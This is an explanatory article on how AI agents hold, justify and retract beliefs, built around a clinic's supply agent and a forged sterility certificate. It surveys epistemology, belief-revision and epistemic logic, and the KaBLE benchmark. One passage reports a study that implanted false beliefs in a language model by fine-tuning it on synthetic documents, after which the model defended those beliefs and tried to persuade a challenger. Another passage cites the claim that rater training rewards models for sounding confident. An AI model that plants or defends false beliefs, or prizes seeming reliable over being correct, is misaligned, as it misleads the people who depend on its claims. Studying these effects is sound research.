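# Belief and knowledge in AI systems: thresholds, validation and the retraction of false beliefs

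## Belief, knowledge and the places where an AI system holds them

An AI agent is a program, now usually a large language model with supporting software, that carries out tasks by reading information, calling other programs and acting on the results. It relies on many propositions while it works. It has checked some of them, taken others from documents or other programs, and guessed others to fill gaps. The study of belief and knowledge in AI systems concerns when an agent may rely on a proposition without checking it again, and how it can retract a proposition that proves false, along with whatever it built on it. The subject draws on epistemology (the philosophy of knowledge), on the logic of belief change, which has been a field of its own since the mid-1980s, and on recent experiments with language models.

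Suppose that a clinic buys its surgical supplies through such an agent, and that the agent holds four claims about one delivery:

- C: the maker's certificate is valid.
- T: an independent laboratory passed batch 7.
- B: batch 7 is sterile.
- S: the surgical kit made from batch 7 may be shipped.

Either the certificate (C) or the laboratory's result (T) is enough for the agent to accept B, and B supports S. If B is false and the agent acts on S, a surgeon opens a contaminated kit.

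### Knowledge requires truth

To believe something is, roughly, to take it to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006) adds that believing requires no active reflection and implies no uncertainty. Most beliefs are mundane, such as the belief that there is a coffee mug on the desk.

Now suppose that a seal failed after the laboratory took its samples, and batch 7 is contaminated. The agent still believes B and has two good reasons to, but it does not know B, because nobody can know what is false. Nearly all philosophers agree on this. Before the 2016 American election, many people "knew" that Hillary Clinton would win, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* reports that most epistemologists treat this use of the word as exaggeration. One philosopher, Hazlett, has argued from such examples that the verb "know" does not require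 truth, but his view remains very controversial. Truth alone is not enough for knowledge, since a lucky guess can be true, and philosophers still dispute what else is needed.

Truth also does not depend on anyone being able to establish it. A coin that nobody looks at has still landed heads or tails, and batch 7 was sterile or not before any laboratory tested it. The agent cannot compare B directly with the batch. It can reread the certificate, query the laboratory or order a second test, but each of these returns another claim that may itself be wrong. Human observers are in a similar position. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock gives the example of a wall that looks grey. Its appearance is a good reason to think it is grey, until one learns that the wall is white and the light is dim.

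An agent therefore cannot follow an instruction to rely only on what it knows, because a well-supported false belief can look exactly like a well-supported true one to the agent. It can, however, mark a claim *as known*, which permits it to rely on the claim without checking it again. The agent grants this permission on evidence and can withdraw it on evidence. Unlike something the agent knows, a claim marked as known can be false. Designers must therefore decide how much evidence a claim needs before the agent marks it as known, and what should make the agent remove the mark.

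### What counts as a belief in a machine

As a working definition, a system believes p if it consistently answers and acts as if p were true. We can mostly set aside whether a program has beliefs in the full human sense.

The half about answers comes from work on question-answering models. In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) expect two things of a system that believes p. It should give the same answer however the question is phrased, and it should answer correctly about what p implies, given its other beliefs. The model they used failed the second test. It answered that a swallow is not a fish, but also that a swallow has gills. When they put its earlier answer before the question about gills, it answered no. An agent that believes B should likewise report that batch 7 is free of live bacteria, however the clinic words the question.

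The philosopher Robert Stalnaker's older definition covers the half about action, and *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies it to language agents. On this account, an agent believes P if it tends to choose the actions that would get it what it wants if P and its other beliefs were true. When the agent's goal is to send out safe kits, releasing the kit is the action that would succeed if B were true. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a believer also treats the content as true when reasoning about other things.

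Definitions of this type face two standard objections. The first is that people with the same belief behave differently if their other beliefs and desires differ. Someone who expects rain, for example, takes an umbrella only if they would rather stay dry. The second is that some beliefs hardly show in behaviour, such as a homebody's belief that there is at least one church in Nice. The first objection applies to agents to some extent. A released kit is poor evidence that the agent believes B if its instructions also tell it to clear all orders by Friday, so testing for the belief requires varying the situation and checking whether the behaviour follows the claim. The second objection seems less troubling here, since a claim can do little harm as long as it affects no answer or action.

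Some philosophers instead look for an internal state that represents p. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four criteria for such a state in language models: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across domains, and use. Neither accuracy nor coherence is enough alone, because many internal structures could meet either criterion without the model relying on them. The behavioural definition is easier to apply to a whole agent, which holds claims in several places, some of them outside the model.

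### Weights, conversation and memory

Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Meets Brain*, distinguish three places where an AI system holds beliefs and knowledge: the model's weights, the text of the current conversation, and a store outside the model.

The weights are numbers that a model learns in training by compressing patterns from a vast body of text. The model uses them to compute each output, without looking anything up. They hold general knowledge, such as what a sterility certificate is. They almost certainly do not hold B, because they stop changing when training ends and the batch is probably newer than that. The weights also contain no list of facts from which an agent could delete a false one. Liang and colleagues describe the contents as probability distributions rather than precise records, which is one reason why models produce confident errors. To change a claim in the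 weights, someone has to train the model further or edit the numbers directly. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in Large Language Models*, report that editing methods can find and rewrite single associations, but that many edits, whether made one after another or all at once, readily disturb other facts.

The context window holds the text of the current conversation, including the agent's instructions, the clinic's messages, and any documents and tool results. Anyone who adds text to the conversation writes to it. The model reads it through attention, which draws on all the earlier text to produce each new word, and keeps intermediate results in a cache. Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Memory for Large Language Models* that items in this cache can't be addressed or updated independently. The usual way to correct a claim is therefore to add a correction further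 down, which leaves the old sentence in place. The surrounding software can also start again with edited text. Models also tend to make less use of text in the middle of a long context than of text at either end.

Agent memory is a store outside the model, for example a set of text files or a database, where an agent keeps claims from one session to the next. *From Storage to Experience* (2026) sets out how it enters a decision. At step t the agent makes an observation o_t and retrieves something relevant from its store M:

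m_t = Retrieve(M, o_t)

It then draws an action a_t from a probability distribution that depends on the weights θ, the standing instruction I, the observation and the retrieved material:

a_t ~ π_θ(a_t | I, o_t, m_t)

All three places appear in these two lines. θ is the weights, M is the agent memory, and I, o_t and m_t make up the model's input text. M does not appear in the second line, so a record that the search fails to return has no effect on the action. A record deleted from M after retrieval is still in the conversation as m_t.

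Changing the store is otherwise easy. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) lists storing, summarising, linking and deleting among its operations, none of which alters the weights. *Learning to Remember* (2026) describes external stores as a layer that people can inspect and update. The store is the natural place to record B and where B came from.

Whether a claim is in the prompt or was trained into the model also affects how firmly the system holds it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave the open model Llama 3.3 70B false claims, including that cakes bake at 450°F. In one condition, they put the claim in the prompt, using the most persuasive of 20 versions. In another, they trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents that took the claim for granted, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. Both methods got the model to use the claim in related tasks, such as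 writing code for a smart oven. But when a second model argued against the claim over four turns, the prompted model often gave it up, while the trained model mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade its opponent.

The trained beliefs varied in strength. A model trained to hold that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. "Consistently", in the working definition, is therefore a matter of degree. The result for prompts may also not apply to the clinic, because most of these claims contradicted something the model had already learned, whereas nothing in the weights contradicts B.

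### Retracting, denying and revising

An agent can stop believing a claim without believing that it is false. In Gärdenfors's (1992) *Belief Revision*, a set of beliefs may contain a sentence, its negation, or neither. An agent that retracts B, the claim that batch 7 is sterile, moves to holding neither B nor not-B, whereas an agent that denies B asserts not-B. After a retraction, the clinic would hold the kit back and order a test, but after a denial it would destroy the batch and warn other buyers.

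Software can easily blur the difference between giving up a belief and believing its negation. In BeliefBank, each belief is a sentence with a label, true or false, and a strength between 0 and 1, for instance "a poodle is a dog", true, 0.9. The label "false" means the system believes the negation. When the system corrects itself by flipping a label, it therefore goes from asserting the sentence to denying it. To retract the belief without denying it, the system would have to drop the entry.

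The logic of belief change gives these moves exact definitions. Let K be everything the agent accepts, including all that follows from it. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006):

- Contraction, K ÷ p, gives a part of K that does not contain p. This is retraction.
- Expansion, K + p, adds p and its consequences and removes nothing.
- Revision, K * p, adds p and removes whatever would contradict it.

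The third follows from the other two by the Levi identity, K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p, where ¬p means "not p". If bacteria grow in a sample from batch 7 and the agent comes to accept not-B, it first contracts by B, then adds not-B.

The contraction has to remove more than B. If K also contains C and a rule that a valid certificate means a sterile batch, B follows again, so either C or the rule must be removed too, and the same holds for T. As Gärdenfors stresses, logic does not determine which to remove, so the choice needs a further criterion.

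### Two kinds of counter-evidence

Outside formal logic, a reason can support a belief without guaranteeing that it is true. A valid certificate is a good reason to accept B, but B could still be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* calls such support "defeasible", meaning that further information can undo it. Pollock calls this information a defeater and distinguishes two kinds.

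A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think the conclusion false. In Pollock's example, someone who has seen many white swans concludes that all swans are white, and then Herbert, an ornithologist, reports that not all of them are. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion. Suppose Simon, a reliable person, says that Herbert is incompetent. This removes the reason to believe Herbert's report, but it isn't a reason to think the report false, since an incompetent ornithologist can still be right.

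For batch 7, a culture that grows bacteria rebuts B. News that the laboratory's incubator was broken that week undercuts the step from T to B. The laboratory did pass the batch, so T remains true, but it is now only weak evidence for B. Discovering that the certificate was forged instead shows that C is false, so C no longer supports B. Neither the broken incubator nor the forgery is evidence that the batch is contaminated.

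Whether B should still stand then depends on its remaining support. On Pollock's account, a conclusion stands as long as at least one argument for it is undefeated.

| What the agent learns | Effect on B | Effect on S |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The certificate is a forgery | Stands, on T alone | Stands |
| The laboratory's incubator was broken | Stands, on C alone | Stands |
| Both of these | Retract | Retract; the kit waits |
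| Bacteria grow in a sample, and a repeat test confirms it | Deny | Deny |

The last row applies only if the repeated culture outweighs both the certificate and the laboratory's pass. When opposing reasons are equally good, Pollock advises believing neither side, as when one reliable witness reports rain outside and another reports none. So even rebutting evidence may justify only retracting a belief, not adopting the opposite one. A single fact can also undercut two supports at once, as it would if the pallet stood in a flooded warehouse after both the certificate and the test.

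To work through any row of the table, the agent needs a justification record, a stored note that B depends on C and T and that S depends on B. A message about a broken incubator mentions neither sterility nor shipping, so without the record, nothing in it would lead the agent to B or to the kit.

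## What would make an AI system's belief knowledge

Suppose the laboratory has not yet reported on batch 7, so the agent accepts B, the claim that the batch is sterile, because of the certificate alone. The certificate is forged, but it has the right layout, a plausible serial number and the maker's name, and nothing in the file gives the agent a reason to doubt it. The forger tests nothing and sells whatever stock he can get, some of it contaminated, but batch 7 happens to be sterile.

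The agent's belief is true, but few people would call it knowledge. Philosophers disagree about what it lacks, and each answer gives a designer something different to check.

### Justified true belief

On the traditional account, someone knows p if p is true, they believe p, and they are justified in believing it. In 1956 the philosopher A. J. Ayer called the last condition the "right to be sure". The agent seems to have that right, because it read a certificate of the usual kind and drew the usual conclusion.

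Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples to this account in 1963. *Principles of Knowledge, Belief and Conditional Belief* (Aucher, 2014) retells one of them. Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, although he has no idea where Brown is. Jones turns out not to own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and justified, but it is not knowledge.

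Gettier assumed that someone can be justified in believing something false, and that justification carries over from a belief to whatever they deduce from it. An agent could hardly work unless both assumptions held. If only true claims could justify a belief, the agent would have to establish that a certificate was genuine before counting it as a reason, and would have to verify each check it used in the same way. If justification did not carry over through deduction, the agent could never rely on a conclusion drawn from its records. The forged certificate case has the same structure as Smith's. The agent has good reason to accept C, the claim that the certificate is valid, but C is false, and B is true for reasons unrelated to C.

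To fix this, Michael Clark suggested in the same year that knowledge must not rest on any false ground. A justification record makes this rule easy to apply, since anyone who learns of the forgery can follow the record from C to B. But the rule is too strict. If a genuine laboratory pass had also come in, B would still rest partly on a falsehood, even though the pass alone would seem to be enough for knowledge. We could instead require only that one sufficient line of support contain no falsehood.

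That version still counts some lucky beliefs as knowledge. Suppose the dealer's folder holds ten certificates, nine of them forged, and the agent happens to open the genuine one. Every claim in the agent's record is then true, but the agent could easily have been fooled. Alvin Goldman made a similar point in 1976 with a driver who looks at a real barn in a district full of fake barn fronts.

### Reliability, sensitivity and safety

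According to *reliabilism*, Goldman's best-known proposal (1979), a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. A process that starts from other beliefs, such as inference, only has to do this when those beliefs are true. The agent reaches B in two steps. It examines the file and concludes that the certificate is valid, then infers from this that the batch is sterile. The inference is reliable, because genuine certificates rarely accompany contaminated goods, but the examination of the file is a weak point.

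The reliability of that examination depends on how we describe it. Accepting documents in the maker's format might be right 99% of the time across all the clinic's suppliers, but only half the time for this dealer. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Engineers run into it when they decide which past cases to count in a check's success rate.

Even a very reliable process sometimes reaches a true conclusion by luck, so reliability alone does not exclude Gettier cases. Under a further test in Goldman's 1976 paper, one knows p only if one can tell the actual situation apart from any relevant alternative in which p is false. The agent can't tell a sterile batch from a contaminated one with the same certificate. This dealer sells both, so the contaminated batch is a relevant alternative and the agent does not know B.

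Robert Nozick's central condition for knowledge, proposed in 1981 and now called *sensitivity*, is that the person would not believe p if p were false. If batch 7 had been contaminated, the forger would have sent the same certificate and the agent would still have believed B, so its belief is not sensitive. Nozick considers only cases in which the person forms the belief by the same method. A grandmother who sees that her grandson is well knows that he is, even if the family would have lied to her had he been ill, because looking at him would not have misled her. Similarly, an agent with an honest laboratory result can know B even if a forged certificate would have convinced it had the batch been contaminated.

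Sensitivity has an awkward consequence for any system that draws inferences. Suppose the laboratory's result makes the agent's belief in B sensitive. If the batch is sterile, it follows that nobody hid contamination in it by swapping the laboratory's sample for a clean one. But if someone had done that, the agent would still have believed that nobody had. So by Nozick's condition the agent knows B but not this obvious consequence of B. Nozick accepted this. A designer who also accepted it could not let the agent mark a conclusion as known merely because the agent had deduced it from claims already marked as known.

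The condition also seems to rule out some ordinary knowledge. In an example Ernest Sosa gave in 1999, someone drops a rubbish bag down a chute and believes that it will soon be in the basement. They would still believe this if the bag had caught on something. Sosa concluded that knowledge instead requires *safety*, which means roughly that the person could not easily have held the belief and been wrong. Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard have defended versions of this idea. Pritchard's version considers the situations close to the actual one where the person forms the belief in the same way, and requires the belief to be true in nearly all of them. The agent's belief about batch 7 is unsafe, because the forger could easily have sent a contaminated crate.

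Suppose instead that the factory sterilises every batch and has never failed, and that a clerk forged the certificate after losing the original. Contamination is a remote possibility, so the belief is safe. It is still not sensitive, since the clerk would have forged the certificate even if the batch were contaminated. I think most people would hesitate to say that the agent knows, because the document it relied on has no connection with the sterilisation.

 

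Pritchard considered a similar case, in which a man reads a broken thermometer while a hidden helper adjusts the room's temperature to match the reading. In 2012 he added the condition that a true belief is knowledge only if its being true is due partly to the believer's own ability.

Sensitivity and safety are not easy to test, even though an engineer can rerun an agent with different inputs. Rerunning it with the same file will only produce the same belief, so the engineer has to work out which files would have arrived if the batch had been contaminated, and that depends on the forger.

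### Knowledge first

Williamson's *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) treats knowledge as a mental state in its own right, which cannot be defined as true belief plus further conditions. He explains belief in terms of knowledge, proposing that to believe p is, roughly, to treat p as if one knew it. He also holds that a person's evidence consists of what they know.

On this view C was never part of the agent's evidence, because C is false. The agent's evidence was only that the file contained a document with a certain text and serial number, which supports B less strongly than a valid certificate would. This suggests that the agent could store "the file contains this document" as an observation and "the certificate is valid" as an inference from it, so that it has to give up only the inference when the forgery is discovered. Williamson's view helps less in deciding whether the agent knows B,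 because he accepts safety as a requirement on knowledge but not as part of a definition.

### Five definitions applied to language models

*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) rewrites five philosophical definitions of knowledge as conditions on language models. The five do not include sensitivity or safety. In the table, a model "believes" p if it gives p high confidence compared with rival answers.

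| Definition | The model knows p if | What one would have to measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True belief | p is true, the model believes p and everything that follows from p, and it believes nothing that implies not-p | Confidence in p, in a large sample of its consequences, and in statements that conflict with it |
| Justified true belief | p is true, the model believes p, and a justification is available | Confidence in p, plus either training text that states p or reasoning whose steps someone has verified |
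| Knowledge as primitive | p is in the model's "knowledge bank" | The contents of a component that stores known propositions, which nobody had yet identified |
| Intellectual virtue | p is true, the model believes p, and only an aim at truth causes the belief | Whether the answer comes from sources the model can tell are reliable, and not from guessing |
| Predictive accuracy | The model probably meets the true-belief condition for p and for relevant consequences of p | The same as for true belief, over a sample of relevant situations |

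Most earlier research on what models know used a simpler test. Researchers gave a model a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is __" and credited it with knowing the fact if it filled the gap correctly. Fierro and colleagues object that this test ignores the fact's consequences, which the true-belief definition relies on to separate beliefs from guesses.

The definitions were tested on a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with the claim that platypuses are mammals. The model said that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs, and that mammals do not lay eggs. Because these answers contradict each other, it did not know the claim by the true-belief definition. It did by the justified-belief definition, because when asked for an explanation, it listed correct features and noted that egg-laying was an exception. It also met the standard of predictive accuracy, since "mammals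 do not lay eggs" is nearly always right. But the failure on true belief may be partly an artefact of the wording, because people also say that mammals do not lay eggs when they mean that mammals typically don't.

The conditions also differ on the forged certificate. An agent that accepts B and its consequences meets the true-belief condition, however it came to accept them. It fails the justification condition only if someone verifies the steps and finds that C is false. It could meet the virtue condition as Fierro and colleagues word it, since it was trying to get the truth. But Linda Zagzebski, whose account they draw on, also requires that the person succeed *because* of the virtuous act. In her example, a careful judge convicts the wrong man on fabricated evidence, but someone secretly swaps him with the real killer, so the judge sentences the right man by accident.

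Their version of the primitive view is further from its source, because in their formal appendix they exempt it from the principle that whatever is known is true, which Williamson insists on. A store of propositions that may be false is closer to a list of claims marked as known than to knowledge.

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. The virtue definition did best, with 62% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists agreeing with it. Only 11% of the philosophers thought that language models had knowledge at the time, against 34% of the computer scientists, but 24% and 55% thought that models could have it in theory. The respondents were volunteers, many of them from mailing lists, and the models they had in mind are now old.

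### Whether a model has beliefs at all

Four of the five definitions require the model to believe p. We can say that it does under the working definition of belief used so far, which requires consistent answers and actions. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) sets a stricter requirement for belief.

They begin with the argument that models have beliefs because models know that Paris is the capital of France, and knowing implies believing. They reject it because we can learn from something that carries information but knows nothing. We can learn about words from a dictionary, for example, and about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow.

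They then grant, for the sake of argument, that a model's internal states represent the world, and ask whether any of these states are beliefs. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant has made no mistake. Training on text alone adjusts a model to predict the next word, so its internal states are defective only if they predict badly. Even an internal model of the world would be there to help with prediction, and a false but simpler one might help more than an accurate one. On this argument, a model trained only to predict text has no beliefs.

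Hofweber and colleagues think that later training can make truth part of what a model's internal states are for, if human raters reward truthful answers and training adjusts the model accordingly. Camera input, or training text selected for being true, might have the same effect. They admit a difficulty with raters, who can reward only what they believe to be true.

DeVilling (2025) argues in *The Polite Liar* that raters prefer fluent and confident answers, so training teaches models to sound reliable. If this were the only training models received, their internal states would exist to please raters, and Hofweber and colleagues' route to belief would fail. But developers also train current models on mathematics and programming tasks where a program checks the answer, which gives correctness a more direct role, at least in those subjects.

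DeVilling denies that models have beliefs, though he asserts this more than he argues for it. He thinks we can assess a model's claims without attributing beliefs to it. When a model tells a customer that a package will arrive on Tuesday, it makes a knowledge claim, and we can ask whether it had any evidence. If it had no access to the tracking data, the claim was unjustified, whatever the model's internal states. This *deflationary* view suits an engineer who has to decide whether to let an agent ship a kit. But the engineer has to check the agent's evidence as well as its output, because the agent could write "batch 7 is sterile" on the basis of a laboratory result, a forged certificate or nothing at all.

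Whether an AI system has beliefs matters more for *coherence norms*, such as not believing both p and not-p. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish a system that breaks these norms, which is irrational, from one to which they don't apply, such as a toaster. A model that merely learns to predict contradictory text has no reason to be coherent, but a model that aims at truth does, because contradictory beliefs can't all be true.

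They extend this to credences, the degrees of belief. Ask the model whether p is the case, and let a be the total probability it gives to answers that assent, such as "yes" or "indeed", and d the total for answers that dissent. Its credence is then:

cr(p) = a / (a + d)

If the model gives a probability of 0.60 to assent, 0.15 to dissent and the rest to evasive replies, its credence in p is 0.60/0.75, or 0.8. This measures only the belief the model reveals in its answers, so it would not work for a model that lies.

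Hofweber and colleagues rely on a result by the philosopher James Joyce to argue that such credences should obey the laws of probability. Suppose an agent has credence 0.7 that batch 7 is sterile and 0.6 that it is not. The agent's inaccuracy is the sum of the squared distances between each credence and the truth, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. That sum is 0.45 if the batch is sterile and 0.65 if it isn't. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45, which add up to 1, would give 0.405 and 0.605, so they are more accurate either way. Joyce showed that whenever credences break the laws of probability, there are others that obey them and are more accurate whatever the truth is.

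The norms have little to do with the problem of the forgery, however, because an agent that trusts the certificate can still be coherent. Hofweber and colleagues also doubt that norms for changing beliefs in response to evidence apply to current language models, since it is unclear what would count as evidence for a model. This seems less of a problem for an agent that can read a certificate and query a laboratory.

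### The logic of K and B

Epistemic logic studies how knowledge and belief are related without first specifying what turns belief into knowledge. In its notation, Kp means "the agent knows p" and Bp means "the agent believes p". Here, p is the claim that batch 7 is sterile.

*An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) explains that, in the standard models, an agent knows or believes p if p is true in every situation it considers possible. For example, someone who measures their height as 5 feet 10 inches, give or take an inch, knows that they are under 6 feet, because the measurement rules out every height of 6 feet or more.

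The usual system for knowledge, S5, has four main principles:

- Distribution: if the agent knows p, and knows that p implies q, it knows q.
- Truth: if the agent knows p, then p is true.
- Positive introspection: if it knows p, it knows that it knows p.
- Negative introspection: if it does not know p, it knows that it does not know p.

The logic of knowledge S5 has a rule that the agent knows every logical truth. The usual system for belief, KD45, has the same principles with B ("believes") in place of K ("knows"), except that beliefs must be consistent but need not be true. The agent may therefore believe something false, but it never believes both p and not-p.

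A model with two situations shows how KD45 allows false beliefs. Batch 7 is sterile in one situation and contaminated in the other, and in both the agent considers only the sterile one possible. If the batch is in fact contaminated, the agent falsely believes that it is sterile. The model satisfies all the KD45 axioms, but it could not be a model of knowledge, because knowledge requires that the agent always consider the actual situation possible.

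### How the assumptions rule out error

Two further principles connect knowledge and belief. Knowing implies believing (if Kp, then Bp), and believing implies believing that one knows (if Bp, then BKp). The second principle sounds odd for a weak belief, such as "I think Mary is in her office, but I'm not sure". It is more plausible for subjective certainty, which is the kind of belief Robert Stalnaker has in mind, because someone who is certain of p seems to themselves to know it.

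Together with S5 for knowledge and consistency for belief, these principles leave no room for error. Halpern, in *Should Knowledge Entail Belief?* (1996), attributes the argument to Wolfgang Lenzen. Suppose that the agent believes p but does not know it:

1. Bp, by supposition.
2. ¬Kp, by supposition.
3. K¬Kp, from 2, by negative introspection.
4. B¬Kp, from 3, because knowing implies believing.
5. BKp, from 1, because believing implies believing that one knows.
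6. Lines 4 and 5 contradict each other, because a consistent agent cannot believe both Kp and ¬Kp.

So whenever the agent believes p, it knows p. Since whatever it knows is true, it has no false beliefs.

The argument works even if p is true, so it also rules out the agent with the forged certificate, whose belief is true but not knowledge. It also avoids the usual complaint about these systems, that real agents fail to draw every logical consequence of what they know, because its six steps use neither distribution nor the rule about logical truths.

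### Which assumption to give up

Most philosophers would drop negative introspection. Aucher gives the example of a professor who is certain that a colleague's seminar is on Thursday, when it is really on Tuesday. She does not know that it is on Thursday, but she certainly does not know that she doesn't know it. Stalnaker (2006), in *On Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, makes the point generally: an agent with a false belief could not know that she lacked knowledge without having inconsistent beliefs. He keeps both linking principles and starts from a weaker logic of knowledge, S4, which has positive but not negative introspection. As Bjorndahl and Özgün (2017) report in *Logic and Topology for Knowledge, Knowability, and Belief*, belief can then be defined from knowledge:

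Bp if and only if ¬K¬Kp

The agent believes p exactly when it does not know that it fails to know p. The agent with the forged certificate fits this description.

Computer scientists often prefer to keep S5 because it suits how they use the word "know". They say that a machine in a network knows whatever its own data guarantee, and a designer can work out what those data do and don't guarantee. The clinic's file is compatible with a contaminated batch, so in this sense the agent does not know p, and it could work out that it doesn't.

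Those who take this approach can give up the principle that believing implies believing that one knows. In *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems*, Friedman and Halpern do so by defining belief as knowing that p is more plausible than not-p. In one of their examples, an agent tests an electronic circuit and gets a wrong output. Either one particular component has failed, or one of several pairs has. If the agent considers one failure more plausible than two, it believes that the single component has failed, while knowing that it might be wrong. The clinic's agent could likewise believe that batch 7 is sterile and still record that it does not know this. Halpern says he is most sympathetic to this general approach, mainly because it makes situations easy to model.

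Halpern also shows that one can keep S5 and the certainty principle by restricting the principle that knowing implies believing. He applies it to claims about the world, such as p, but not to claims about the agent's own knowledge, such as ¬Kp. This blocks step 4. He notes that the arguments for this restricted principle concerned only claims about the world, and it is unclear what would justify a belief like "I do not know p". The agent then believes that it knows p even though its information implies that it does not, which is a little strange but describes an overconfident agent quite well.

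Bjorndahl and Özgün think the two linking principles seem plausible together only because "know" changes meaning between them. Knowing implies believing if knowledge means having evidence that guarantees p. Believing implies believing that one knows only if "knows" means that such evidence exists, whether or not one has it. They therefore add a separate operator for what is *knowable*. Certainty about p then implies certainty that one could come to know p. This is a reasonable rule for the clinic, where the agent should not be certain that batch 7 is sterile unless it thinks that some test could establish this.

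None of these repairs is safe for every agent. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) considers agents that can reason about sentences referring to themselves. For such an agent, KD45 is strong enough to derive Löb's theorem, which says that if the agent believes "if I believe q, then q is true", it believes q. Suppose q is a contradiction. The agent never believes a contradiction, by the consistency principle, so the "if" sentence is trivially true. The agent believes every theorem, including this one, so it believes the contradiction. An earlier logic by Kraus and Lehmann, which escapes the collapse by dropping the certainty principle, fails for the same reason. Real agents do not reason from a complete set of axioms, but the result is a reason not to build one that formally guarantees its own consistency.

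### What an agent can find out by looking at itself

An agent can look up whether it has marked p as known, and software can make the answer reliable whether or not p is marked. The agent can therefore tell by introspection whether p has the label, but not whether it knows p, because knowledge also depends on the batch and on where the certificate came from.

The agent also can't find a particular mistake by listing its beliefs and asking which are wrong, since it takes each of them to be true. *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) shows, relatedly, that no agent that satisfies KD45 can believe "p, but I don't believe p". Such an agent can, however, consistently believe that one of two claims is true and that it doesn't believe that claim. For example, if it believes that either batch 7 or batch 8 is sterile but doesn't know which,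 it can recognise that it is missing a true belief without being able to say which one.

An agent that labels everything it accepts as known behaves like Stalnaker's certain believer and cannot record "sterile, but I don't know it". With a second label for claims it merely believes, it can record its doubts about batch 7 and order a test. The second label helps only when the agent has doubts, and a good forgery raises none. To discover the forgery, the agent needs information the forger does not control, such as the maker's own list of serial numbers.

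## Whether language models tell belief, knowledge and fact apart

Suppose a nurse tells the clinic's agent, "I believe the maker has recalled batch 7", but there was no recall. The agent should record that she believes it and check with the maker. If it records the recall as fact, the clinic throws away good stock. If it records only that there was no recall, nobody will find out why she stopped using the batch.

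People who ask whether language models understand the difference between belief and knowledge may mean any of three abilities, and a model can have one without the others. The first is handling the words "believes" and "knows" correctly when people use them. The second is accurately reporting how sure it is of its own answers. The third is having an internal state that differs between familiar and unfamiliar subjects, whether or not this affects what the model writes.

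### The KaBLE benchmark

The best-known evidence on how language models handle the words for belief, knowledge and fact comes from KaBLE, a set of questions that Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Belief in the Machine*. The journal version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 and tests 24 models on 13,000 questions.

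As Dolan (2025) describes in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth and belief*, the researchers began with 1,000 sentences on ten subjects, including history, medicine and mathematics. Half state facts that they had checked against sources such as Britannica and NASA. The other half are versions that they made false by changing a detail. They put each sentence into 13 question forms, and the model had to choose "yes", "no" or "undeterminable". These are the answers that Suzgun and colleagues accept, where p is the sentence:

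| Question | If p is true | If p is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is it true that p? | Yes | No or undeterminable |
| p. Is it true that p? | Yes | No set answer |
| I know that p. Is it true that p? | Yes | No set answer |
| I believe that p. Is it true that p? | Yes | No or undeterminable |
| I believe that p. Do I believe that p? | Yes | Yes |
| I believe that p. Do I really believe that p? | Yes or undeterminable | Yes or undeterminable |
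| James believes that p. Does James believe that p? (and the same for Mary) | Yes | Yes |
| James believes that p. Mary does not. Does James believe that p? (and with the names swapped) | Yes | Yes |
| James knows that Mary knows that p. Is it true that p? | Yes | No set answer |
| The same, but: does Mary know that p? | Yes | No set answer |
| The same, but: does James know that p? | Yes or undeterminable | No set answer |

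The main result concerns the fifth row. In one item, the speaker says "I believe that cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis" and asks the model whether the speaker believes it. The right answer is "yes" even if the belief is false, because the speaker has just stated it. GPT-4o gave the right answer for 98.2% of true beliefs but only 64.4% of false ones. DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, was right for over 90% of true beliefs but only 14.4% of false ones.

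Models did much better when the believer was someone other than the user. According to Dolan, the newer models, from GPT-4o onwards, correctly attributed false beliefs to James or Mary 95% of the time, but to the user only 62.6%. They can therefore follow a sentence about believing something false, and their difficulty comes from the believer being the user.

The abstract states that all the models "systematically fail" to acknowledge users' false beliefs, but the scores vary widely. Llama 3.3 70B acknowledged 94.2% of these beliefs. Its score fell to 63.6% when the question became "Do I *really* believe" it, even though "undeterminable" also counted as correct for that question.

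### Acknowledging a belief and correcting it

Some press coverage reversed the finding. The summary at the top of Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion* describes the models as failing to "correct the false belief", but according to the press release below it, the models corrected users instead of acknowledging the users' beliefs. KaBLE does not penalise the correction itself, and a model that answers "yes" and adds that the belief is a myth gets full marks.

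The senior author, James Zou, argues in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* that models lack a complete or consistent picture of the person they are talking to. A simpler explanation is that hardly anyone says "I believe that p" and then asks whether they believe it, so a model may treat the question as a clumsy way of asking whether p is true. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, one of the outside experts in Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify*, likewise describes the error as a premature fact check.

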